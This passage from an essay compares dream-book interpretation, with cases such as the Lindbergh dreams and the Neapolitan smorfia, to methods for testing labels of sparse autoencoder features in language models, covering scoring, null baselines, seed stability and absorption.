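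Language models may also become more confident just because an explanation is present. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimate the error in forecasts of a household's electricity use. The models' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 when they saw only the data behind a forecast and 3.92 when they also had a written explanation, but the explanation did not make them more accurate. The difference in confidence is small enough to be chance. However, Lukassen and colleagues conclude from a separate control with placebo explanations that the presence of text raises confidence, not its content.

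A direct test of feature labels would not be difficult. Researchers could show people and models a mix of texts that do and don't activate a feature, with either its best available label or a plausible wrong one like "third-person singular verbs", and count how often they accept each kind of label. If raters accepted 90% of the good labels and 60% of the wrong ones, a rater's approval would raise the odds that a label is good by a factor of only 1.5.

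## Prediction tests on fresh cases

People can test a dream-book entry or a feature label without asking whether anyone finds it convincing. They write down the meaning, decide what will count as a miss, and then apply the meaning to cases that played no part in producing it. To test the entry that says eggs mean unexpected money, they would first state how much money counts as "unexpected" and then follow up with everyone who dreams of an egg.

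### Dreams recorded before the event

In March 1932, kidnappers took the infant son of the aviator Charles Lindbergh. The psychologists Henry Murray and D. R. Wheeler appealed through newspapers for dreams about the case and received about 1,300 before anyone found the boy's body. They reported in 1937 that the boy was dead in about 5% of the dreams, and that only four of the dreams also had him in a grave among trees, where his body was found.

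Anyone who had trusted the majority of these dreamers would have expected the boy to come home. The four good matches are harder to interpret, because people who worry about a kidnapped child might dream of a grave in a wood whether or not the child is alive.

Murray and Wheeler counted literal matches, so a defender of dream books could reply that other dreams had foretold the death in symbols. To test this, someone who had not read any of the dreams would have to list the images that a particular dream book connects with a child's death. They could then count those images in the Lindbergh dreams and in dreams about a kidnapped child who came home safely.

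A dated diary also puts the dream on record before the event. In *The Rarity of Unambiguous Symbols in Dreams*, Paquette (2016) reviewed 11,850 scenes from dreams he had written down over 25 years. In one scene, someone put a talking egg in a sock and smashed it into a wall. The next night, he saw the same thing on the television show Saturday Night Live.

This match is closer than most in Artemidorus, and Paquette regards it as precognition. But he had not decided beforehand which events would count or how soon they had to happen, and he judged the matches himself. He was likely to find some strange coincidences between thousands of scenes and 25 years of events. He also took the egg literally, not as a symbol. By his criteria, unambiguous symbols were extremely rare in his dreams, so even if some of the dreams were prophetic, a list of symbols would not have helped him much.

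Paquette also cites a 1970 experiment in which Ullman and Krippner chose target images and checked whether they appeared in a sleeper's dreams. The researchers used eight targets over eight nights and counted no misses. The following year, Belvedere and Foulkes reported that they had failed to replicate the result. Even a success would not have supported any dream-book entry, because the dreams only had to resemble the images.

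Paquette quotes the dream researcher Wamsley as saying in 2013 that no system for decoding dream symbols had any empirical support. A system can lack support without having failed a test, but whoever sells a dream book has the burden of providing evidence for its entries.

### Betting on a dream

The entries in the *smorfia*, a Neapolitan dream book for lottery players, are unusually easy to check. The book gives each dream image a number from 1 to 90. A dead man is 47, and a dead man who speaks is 48. The Italian lottery draws five of the 90 numbers for each of ten cities, so 47 has a 5/90 chance, or about 5.6%, of coming up in any one Naples draw.

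A player still has to choose the city and the draw beforehand. If a 47 in any of the ten cities counts as a match, the chance of a match is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. If the player also allows three draws, the chance rises to 82%.

A winning bet on one number pays roughly 11 times the stake, so a player gets back about 60% of the money on average. The entry would have to raise the chance from 5.6% to about 9% for the player to break even. If it doubled the chance, a test with about 165 separate draws would detect the effect four times out of five. If a thousand people in Naples dream of dead men before the same draw, they will all win or all lose, so they count as one draw.

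### The dog with six legs

In *Interpretation Tested by Experiment*, McDowell, Roberts and McRoberts (2024) tested descriptions of a dreamer's personality drawn from his dream, rather than predictions of his future. A class in New York interpreted the dream of a 52-year-old man, knowing only his age and sex. He had dreamed of two six-legged dogs with the faces of little old ladies. One raised a paw for help, and he took her hand and walked her down to a low place like a mall.

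The class concluded that the dreamer was too much "in his head" and avoided his own vulnerability by helping others. The person who had brought the dream then described him as a professor who had given up working with clay and was now building a studio to return to it, and who did a lot for other people and disliked asking for help. McDowell and colleagues counted four predictions as supported and one as falsified.

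Although the interpretation was blind, the scoring was not. The woman who brought the dream heard the whole interpretation before she described the dreamer, and when the instructor asked whether the dreamer disliked being vulnerable, she agreed. The researchers listed the five predictions after the class and judged for themselves whether her description fitted. They used several of the same remarks to support more than one prediction. They also describe no control dreams, so we can't tell how well the same interpretation would have fitted another 52-year-old man.

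The researchers reply that the bringer had known the dreamer for years and would have been loyal to him, not to the class. In another class, the bringer joined only after the interpretation was finished, and the fit was reportedly just as good. This addresses one of the problems, but the researchers still judged the fit themselves. They also chose the dreams, and document eight of more than 100 classes.

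McDowell and colleagues' treatment of the failed prediction is also a problem. The class had suggested that the man needed encouragement to help people, but he already helped people. McDowell and colleagues write that they should have rejected this suggestion at once because it contradicted the dream. In answer to the charge of cherry-picking, they say that all the predictions consistent with the dream's details were supported. This removes the miss from the count after they learned it was a miss.

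A fairer version would take little more work. A judge who had not attended the classes could receive the eight interpretations and eight descriptions of the dreamers in random order and try to pair them. Guessing would give one correct pair on average, and four or more about 2% of the time. The descriptions would have to leave out details that also appear in the dream, such as the fact that the man keeps dogs.

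Even a clear success would support this class's way of reading a whole dream, not a fixed list of symbols. McDowell and colleagues warn therapists against taking meanings from a "cookbook".

### Scoring a label on new texts

A researcher can run new text through a network and see almost immediately whether a feature is active. In the usual tests, researchers give a language model judge only the feature's label and some text, then compare its predictions with the real activations.

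In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give 0. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2, predictions of 0, 0, 3 and 1 get a perfect score because they are exactly proportional to the real values.

In detection, the judge reads whole excerpts and decides which activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the ones that activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that these two methods use at most a fifth of the resources that simulation does.

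The three scores can differ for the same label. Suppose a feature responds to "shall not" in "the tenant shall not keep a dog". The label "legal contracts" would help a judge with detection, because the excerpt clearly comes from a contract, but not with fuzzing, because every token in the excerpt comes from that contract. The label "wording that imposes an obligation" would help with both.

Researchers often report detection as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the judge gives a random activating text a higher rating than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two activating texts get ratings of 0.9 and 0.4, and two inactive ones get 0.6 and 0.1. There are four ways to pair an activating text with an inactive one, and the activating text has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with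 0.5 for guessing.

### One label with four scores

An AUROC depends heavily on which texts the researcher puts in the test. The contract feature from earlier was active on 1,000 tokens, of which only 300 came from contracts, although all of the top 20 did. Suppose the judge reads each token in context and answers "yes" to every contract and "no" to everything else. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is

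(1 + h − f)/2

where h is the share of activating examples that get a "yes" and f is the share of inactive examples that do.

| Activating examples | Inactive examples | h | f | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top 20 | Random | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| Random | Random | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.65 |
| The top 20 | All from contracts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Random | All from contracts | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

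The same wrong label scores nearly perfectly in the first test and worse than guessing in the last. The last test is deliberately a poor estimate of everyday accuracy, since real text isn't all contracts, but it would quickly show that the feature responds to something other than contracts.

The inactive contracts in the table are hard negatives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for such texts among inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones. They report that these sentences falsify labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods, which tend to produce labels that are too broad.

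The hard negatives in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. McCann's proposed discrimination score relies on a similar comparison. The experiment is also careful to take its labels from one set of articles and its test texts from another, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Two language models write labels, and each tests only the other's.

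It can be even simpler to write new texts that fit a label and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* includes a feature that Neuronpedia described as responding to web development instructions, but new texts written from that description did not activate it at all. The paper presents this case to show the strengths of a rival method, so we can't infer from it how often Neuronpedia's labels fail.

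Comparing a new label with an existing one is a much weaker test. In *SAEVerbalizer*, labels from the best version of the method agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of a broad sample of features with especially good labels. The paper acknowledges that this agreement does not show that either label is correct.

### Lucky draws and lost information

A good score can also be luck. Suppose 250 labels are equally good, and a judge using any of them answers correctly 80% of the time. If each label is tested on 20 texts, about three will get a perfect score by chance. A researcher who picked the highest-scoring labels would choose these three, although they are no better than the rest.

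van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that this matters in practice. They scored about 250 features in each of two language models and repeated the process with different wording, different texts and different labelling models. When they only reworded the labels, lasting differences between features accounted for 82% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 93% in the other. When they drew a new random set of activating examples, the figures fell to 18% and 7%.

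The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another little or no more than they would by chance. The average score was much steadier, so a researcher could still learn something about the features as a group. On four collections of text, the average detection score in the smaller model was only 0.66 to 0.69, even under the easiest conditions in the table above, with the top activating examples and random inactive ones.

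Researchers disagree about fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues found that it correlated better with human scores (0.69) than simulation (0.60) or detection (0.59) did. But van der Ben and colleagues found it unreliable in every condition, even when they only reworded the label. A score that changes so much on repetition could hardly correlate at 0.69 with any other measure, so fuzzing was probably more stable in the earlier study. Its reliability seems to depend a lot on how researchers run it.

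Yes-or-no tests also don't measure how strongly a text activates a feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes 80 artificial features with known meanings. Each had a correct label and a false one that described the right texts but reversed their order of strength. A judge who only has to say whether a text activates the feature will give the same answers with either label. As expected, detection and fuzzing were much worse at identifying the correct label than a method that took strength into account.

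Some newer methods use test results to improve the label. *SAGE* (2025) describes an automated system that proposes several explanations, tests them on the feature and revises them. This is a sensible way to write labels, but a text that led to a revision is no longer a fresh case, so the final label needs to be tested on texts the system has never used.

### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

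Labels for abstract activities are harder to test than labels for contracts, because the activity usually comes with particular words. Several research groups have reported SAE features for reasoning, which they found by looking for features that are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that responds only to those words would show the same difference in activity.

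*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such features. If the directions don't overlap, the sparsity penalty weakens each active entry by λ/2 and sets any entry that would start below λ/2 to zero. Suppose λ is 0.2, so the cutoff is 0.1, and a solution contains a verbal cue with strength 0.5 along one direction. The SAE keeps the cue at strength 0.4. Suppose the reasoning has a total strength of 1, but is spread evenly over 400 directions because people can reason in many ways. Its strength along each direction is 1/√400 = 0.05, which is below the cutoff, so the SAE drops all of it, although its total strength was twice the cue's.

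Ma and colleagues use this idealised argument only to motivate their experiments. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

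That range includes features with only a small increase, and Ma and colleagues counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. Even so, the increase was large for 23% to 66% of the features in the 14 main combinations, which means that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few words with no reasoning around them.

They studied 248 of the remaining features more closely. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. Text without reasoning had to produce at least half the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase of real reasoning had to fall below a twentieth of that maximum. The model had up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three of each kind.

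None of the 248 features passed. In one example, a feature activates on a complaint that begins with "Okay" and describes a noisy coffee machine, but not on a proof about rational numbers.

This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for these features, but the test was very strict. Ten rounds of searching can show that exceptions exist but not how common they are, and a feature that matched its label on 95% of ordinary texts might still fail. It would help to run the same search on features with uncontroversial labels, such as "Arabic script", to see how many pass. Ma and colleagues also don't claim that the models lack an internal representation of reasoning, since it could be spread over many features.

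### Finding the odd one out

Like Tian and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose (2026) leave out the label in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They test whether the excerpts that activate a feature have anything recognisable in common. They show a person or a language model four such excerpts and one that does not activate the feature, and ask which is the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

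The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model, and were right 64% of the time on average. Their accuracy rose to 78% with the most strongly activating excerpts. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features correlated with theirs at 0.83, so a language model can probably do most of this testing.

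In a variant, all five excerpts activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different strength from the other four. A language model found the intruder 51% of the time when it was among the weakest activations and the others were among the strongest. If the feature had one meaning and was simply on or off, the model should have done no better than chance. Many features therefore seem to change in meaning as they become more active, which a label without a threshold can't capture.

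The second method uses a small model, so it does not need a powerful judge. The model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and the score depends on whether a new activating excerpt is closer to the other activating excerpts than to the inactive ones. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results, compared with 0.48 for ordinary detection scores, which use labels. The difference suggests that much of what detection measures is the quality of the label or the judging.

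In an intruder test, a reader could probably pick out a cake recipe from the contract feature's activating excerpts, since those are mostly rules and obligations. The reader could do this without being able to say exactly what the excerpts have in common. The test therefore supports the claim that a feature has some recognisable pattern, but not any particular description of that pattern. As with the random directions in BERT, a pattern is also weak evidence that the network learned to use the feature.

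### Bad labels and bad features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for working out why an explanation fails and applied it to all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating excerpts, three labels from different language models, and three scores for each label. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting a sample by hand, and a simple classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

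According to the three resulting classifications, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. For 43% to 46%, the excerpts had no coherent pattern, so no label could have been right. The labelling models had missed a real pattern in only 5% to 9%. If these classifications are correct, better instructions for the labelling models would help with only a small share of the failures, and researchers should work on the SAE first.

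The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from about 100 features that an expert sorted by hand. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had sorted with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' judgments scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's scored only between 0.23 and 0.29. The safest result is probably that all three experts agreed incoherent features were the main problem.

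When Kim and colleagues used fixed thresholds on automatic scores instead of the experts, they caught only 10% of the incoherent features in the reference set and classified 58% as well-explained.

In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, three ways of labelling 40 features all produced detection and fuzzing scores close to chance. Two of the methods used a description of the network's activations, and the third used the five top examples. The experiment included no labels known to be good, so either the labels or the test could explain the low scores. It deserves much less weight than the larger studies, in which typical scores were above chance.

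Some failures appear only when researchers compare features. One of the experts using *DECODE* found a feature that activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The label "words beginning with 'sta'" could easily pass a detection test with random inactive texts, because few of those texts would contain "state". A hard negative containing "state" would expose the exception.

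On this evidence, the labels most likely to pass are narrow ones that name something visible in the text, such as a script or a particular word, especially if they come with a threshold. If a label passes against hard negatives, a researcher can use it to predict which new texts of the same kind will activate the feature. No one has established that much for the dream-book entries discussed here. But the test doesn't show what the network does with the feature, which could activate on every contract without affecting the output.

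## Control comparisons: chance, untrained networks and repeated runs

A label can accurately predict how a feature responds to new texts without describing anything the network learned, because labels for an untrained network might predict just as well. Judging how impressive a score is therefore requires a null baseline, which is the result the method gives when there is nothing learned, or nothing true, to find.

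### Dice and shuffled dreams

In Cicero's dialogue, the brothers use dice to argue about chance. Romans called the best throw with four dice the Venus. Quintus grants that one Venus is chance, but asks whether anyone would still say so if a hundred throws in a row were all Venuses. Marcus replies that everyone who plays often throws a Venus sometimes, and occasionally two or three in a row. People dream nearly every night, so he isn't surprised that some dreams come true.

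If a Venus throw comes up 4% of the time, someone who throws 1,000 times should expect about 40 of them, with two in a row once or twice. The chance of getting 100 in 100 throws would be about one in 10¹⁴⁰. Both brothers are therefore right about dice, but they didn't know the total number of dreams.

A dream book can have a null baseline even if nobody knows any of the probabilities. Someone records what each person in a town dreamed and what happened to them, then shuffles the outcomes among the people at random and counts how often the entry still fits. In the invented town with no link, 100 of the 1,000 people dreamed of eggs and 50 received money, so shuffling gives an average of 100 × 50/1,000 = 5 fulfilled egg dreams, the same as the real number. The average after shuffling is 1.1 in the town where egg dreams were favourable and 12.5 in the town where they were unfavourable. All three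 towns had the same five stories of fulfilled dreams, but five is above the baseline only in the favourable town.

Shuffling also controls for flexible interpretation. An interpreter who can choose among ten readings after the event has the same choice with the shuffled outcomes, so this freedom raises the number of matches in both the real and the shuffled data.

### Labels for untrained networks

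The equivalent test for feature labels is to label a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of language models built for research, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

They compared each trained model with three versions that had random parameters:

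- **Fully re-randomised:** They replaced every parameter with a random number, but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix.
- **Trained embeddings kept:** They did the same, except that they kept the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter and leave the network.
- **Before training:** They used the original model as it was before its first training step.

Another control, the noise control, used the trained model but replaced a token's usual list of numbers with fresh random ones each time the token occurred. The word "dog" would therefore look like a different word every time.

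Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on layers of every version and sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the features and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the AUROC scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. On most measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, the randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where the researchers tried it.

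A good average label score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything. But the labels for the randomised networks were not necessarily false. One feature in the largest randomised model was active on the word "small", and its label mentioned adjectives describing size. Another was active on "tasks" and had a label about tasks and jobs.

A random network can have such features because "small" enters it as the same list of numbers each time. Suppose the incoming lists have the form Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE could find the new direction for "small" as easily as the old one. In the noise control, "small" doesn't enter as the same list each time, which would explain why the control's labels failed.

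Real networks also have steps that are not simple multiplication. In small artificial experiments, Heap and colleagues found that these steps may make activations even sparser than the input. They did not establish which of the two effects matters more in a full-sized model.

Shuffling dream outcomes and randomising a network test different claims. If an entry fits shuffled outcomes as well as real ones, the dream doesn't help predict the outcome. If a label fits a feature in a random network, the label may be accurate, but it describes a property of the input text that the network passed along. A researcher who finds a feature for "small" in a trained network can't tell from the label score whether training contributed to it.

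### Where training makes a difference

The label scores of trained and random networks overlap less in small models. Bricken and colleagues found that the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues found that randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed in larger models. This is only partly reassuring, since the models that people most want to understand are much larger than any of these.

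A better reply is that features in trained networks become less tied to single words. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token t. A feature that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits. If its activation is divided equally among eight different tokens, the entropy is 3 bits.

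Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. But only the trained models had features that combined high entropy with good label scores. These features responded to varied words that one description could still cover, as we'd expect if the network had learned to group them.

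Results from chess also fit this explanation. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and others in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a network trained on chess games than in a random one. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others, depends on the positions of several pieces, so a random network cannot convey it by passing along a single input symbol.

The average scores don't show these differences. For an individual feature, a label such as "the word 'small'" needs a comparison with a randomised network before it can count as evidence of learning. A label that covers many different wordings is better evidence, provided it also scores well on new texts.

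### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation.

In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's weights stayed random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder could learn. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

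GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each version of the SAE, all for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. It then used each label to predict which of 100 texts activated the feature, when half of them did. On average, it was right 90% of the time with the fully trained SAE's labels and 88% with the soft-frozen SAE's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the soft-frozen SAE achieved more than nine tenths of the fully trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Features in the partly random SAEs had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

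Two other tests separate the versions more clearly. Reconstruction is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. In the editing test, researchers change feature values to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. A higher score means the intended fact changed and the others did not. The reconstruction and editing scores come from two different SAE designs.

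| Version | Reconstruction | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Only the soft-frozen SAE comes close to the fully trained one on both tests, but training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is any direction at right angles to it. Training can set u freely, and the result has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02. A soft-frozen direction can therefore have a cosine similarity with a useful direction about 30 times higher than chance. Training could also change the encoder freely, and the encoder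 determines which texts activate a feature.

The frozen encoder, a stricter baseline for labels, did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. Still, 30% of the 73,728 features in this SAE would be about 22,000, far more than a researcher would need to fill a page with convincing examples.

The size of the dictionary causes a similar problem in sparse probing. In this test, researchers search all the features for the one that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews. A single frozen-decoder feature was right 70% of the time, the same as the best feature in the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will line up with the concept by chance, just as Marcus's archer will hit the target if he shoots for long enough.

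The same study also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated lists of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 directions, and trained four SAE designs on the lists. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200, though its reconstruction score was about 0.67. When some directions were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, all four designs scored about 0.71 on reconstruction, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%. The recovered directions were mostly the common ones.

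Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. That seems right, since a fully trained SAE did beat the strict baselines on reconstruction and editing. But an SAE's label score should appear next to that of a frozen version, just as a drug's recovery rate should appear next to the placebo's.

### Copied books and repeated runs

Agreement between attempts can also be evidence if the attempts are independent. Suppose ten interpreters each toss a coin to call a dream good or bad. All ten will agree on about one dream in 512, but they will agree on every dream if nine of them copy the first.

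Dream books are closer to the second case. Artemidorus was one of the main sources of the *Somniale Danielis*, so an entry that appears in both may rest on one opinion. Scribes copied and translated the *Somniale* for centuries, and scholars think thousands of versions once existed.

The copies also disagree, for example in the Latin and Italian entries on shaving one's beard. Historians now study such differences to learn what mattered to people in a particular region or town. This is sensible, but it treats the entries as evidence about their copyists rather than about the future.

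An SAE's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Training again with a new seed is like asking another interpreter. If both SAEs learn the same features, those features are at least not an accident of the starting weights.

Comparing two SAEs is a weaker test when they start from the same seed, because the common starting point could make them agree more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, discuss another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. They learned from Google DeepMind's researchers that all the SAEs in the collection that group used had started from the same seed, and they think the success probably depended on this.

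### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a pair as shared if the encoder and the decoder both gave that pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

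SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Two larger SAEs, each with 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30%.

The unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some scored very well. One feature in the first Pythia SAE had a label about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its nearest partner in the second SAE had a label about characters inside longer words, with a score of 0.56. Someone who had labelled only the second SAE would have had no reason to think a feature for those citations existed. By contrast, both SAEs had a feature for percent signs, with scores of 0.95 and 0.97.

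These percentages depend on how researchers build the SAE. Overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew. It was higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that smaller SAEs trained from different seeds shared over 90% of their features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, training 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They estimated how often each feature reappeared in the other SAEs, and the average was about 75%. This is much higher than in the earlier study, but the model was different, the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Few features were near the average, because many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none.

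The unstable features mattered less. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, removing the unstable ones did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Labels for unstable features also contained the word "substring" more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable features) and "phrase" less often (4%, compared with 32%).

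However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run together cover much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they aren't just noise. Suppose one SAE learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Adding and subtracting the right amounts of the directions in either set can produce any list of three numbers. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is ⅔, so none would count as shared at a cutoff of 0.7.

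If the network's activations don't favour particular directions within this region, the seed determines which set the SAE learns. A person could write a plausible label for each of the six directions, but it would be pointless to argue about which three were the network's real features. The labels might still accurately describe when each direction is active.

A researcher who can train several SAEs could label only the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from such features, and after brief further training these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs. This removes features that depend on the random seed, but it doesn't validate the labels, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. All 96 SAEs learned from the same network and the same kind of text, and a labelling model could make the same mistake about a feature each time it recurred.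 Agreement can reflect a shared mistake, as it did among the clinicians and students who linked atypical eyes with suspicion.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of features in an SAE also affects what there is to label. A feature for legal contracts in a small SAE might split into separate features for leases, loans and employment contracts in a larger one. The labels in both SAEs could be accurate, but a count of "the concepts in the network" would depend on the SAE size the researcher chose.

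According to Gerasimov and colleagues, a 2025 study by Leask and others showed that features vary with dictionary size. Leask's group concluded that SAE features are not canonical units, meaning they are not the single correct set of parts into which a network divides. Paulo and Belrose report that the same study also found that a second SAE, trained on the first one's directions, can break them down into more specific features.

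Absorption leaves a broad feature with exceptions, like the animal feature that stays inactive on elephants. Similarly, a feature for words beginning with L may be inactive on "lion" because that word has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a is the direction for an initial L and b is the direction for whatever else is distinctive about "lion". The activation for "lion" is a + b. With separate columns for a and b, the SAE needs two entries of size 1, and the penalty is 2λ. If the "lion" column instead points along (a + b)/√2, one entry of size √2 gives the same reconstruction, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The SAE then doesn't need the L feature for this word.

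The label "words beginning with L" would still fit every text that activates the broader feature. Someone would have to test the word "lion" to discover that the feature doesn't activate on it, much as the expert who found the feature for "sta" had to notice that "state" was missing. Unlike splitting, which makes a broad label cover several features, absorption leaves exceptions to a label that looks right.

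Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the disagreement between seeds. They found no sign of absorption in their Pythia SAEs, although they acknowledge the available test may not work well on that part of the network.

A feature can also stop activating when someone rewords a text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active in TopK SAEs. As K, the number of features the SAE keeps for each input, rose from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 65% to 50%. Changing the dictionary size had little effect. Reconstruction improved as K rose, so choosing K by reconstruction alone would have made the rare features less reliable.

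Features seem to drop out after a paraphrase mainly because they compete for the K places. A small change in wording can push a feature just below the cutoff even if the evidence for it has barely changed. In one SAE, features nearest the cutoff dropped out after 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it after 0.6%. A feature whose label names a meaning should stay active when only the wording changes. Some of the losses are harmless, though, because a feature for a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes that word.

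### Neurons or SAE features

These problems come from the SAE, so some researchers have gone back to labelling the network's own neurons. Researchers had moved away from this because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two kinds of unit on how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb to match its subject. They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for this behaviour. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average value and measured how strongly the model still preferred "are" to "is" after "The parents". Suppose this preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 when every unit is set to its average, and 3.8 when only the circuit works normally. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.8 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.95.

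About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, so the neuron circuits were as small as those built from SAE features. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Researchers had often measured a layer's output after the network had mixed its neurons together, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. A better method of choosing the units removed the remaining difference in size.

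This is good evidence that an SAE isn't needed to find a small circuit for this task. It is weaker evidence about labels, because 200 neurons could perform the task even if nobody could describe what each one responds to.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) makes the broader claim that people can now understand most neurons. Cammarata, who helped label GPT-2's neurons at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. He thinks that he and other researchers misread the early examples that persuaded them that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

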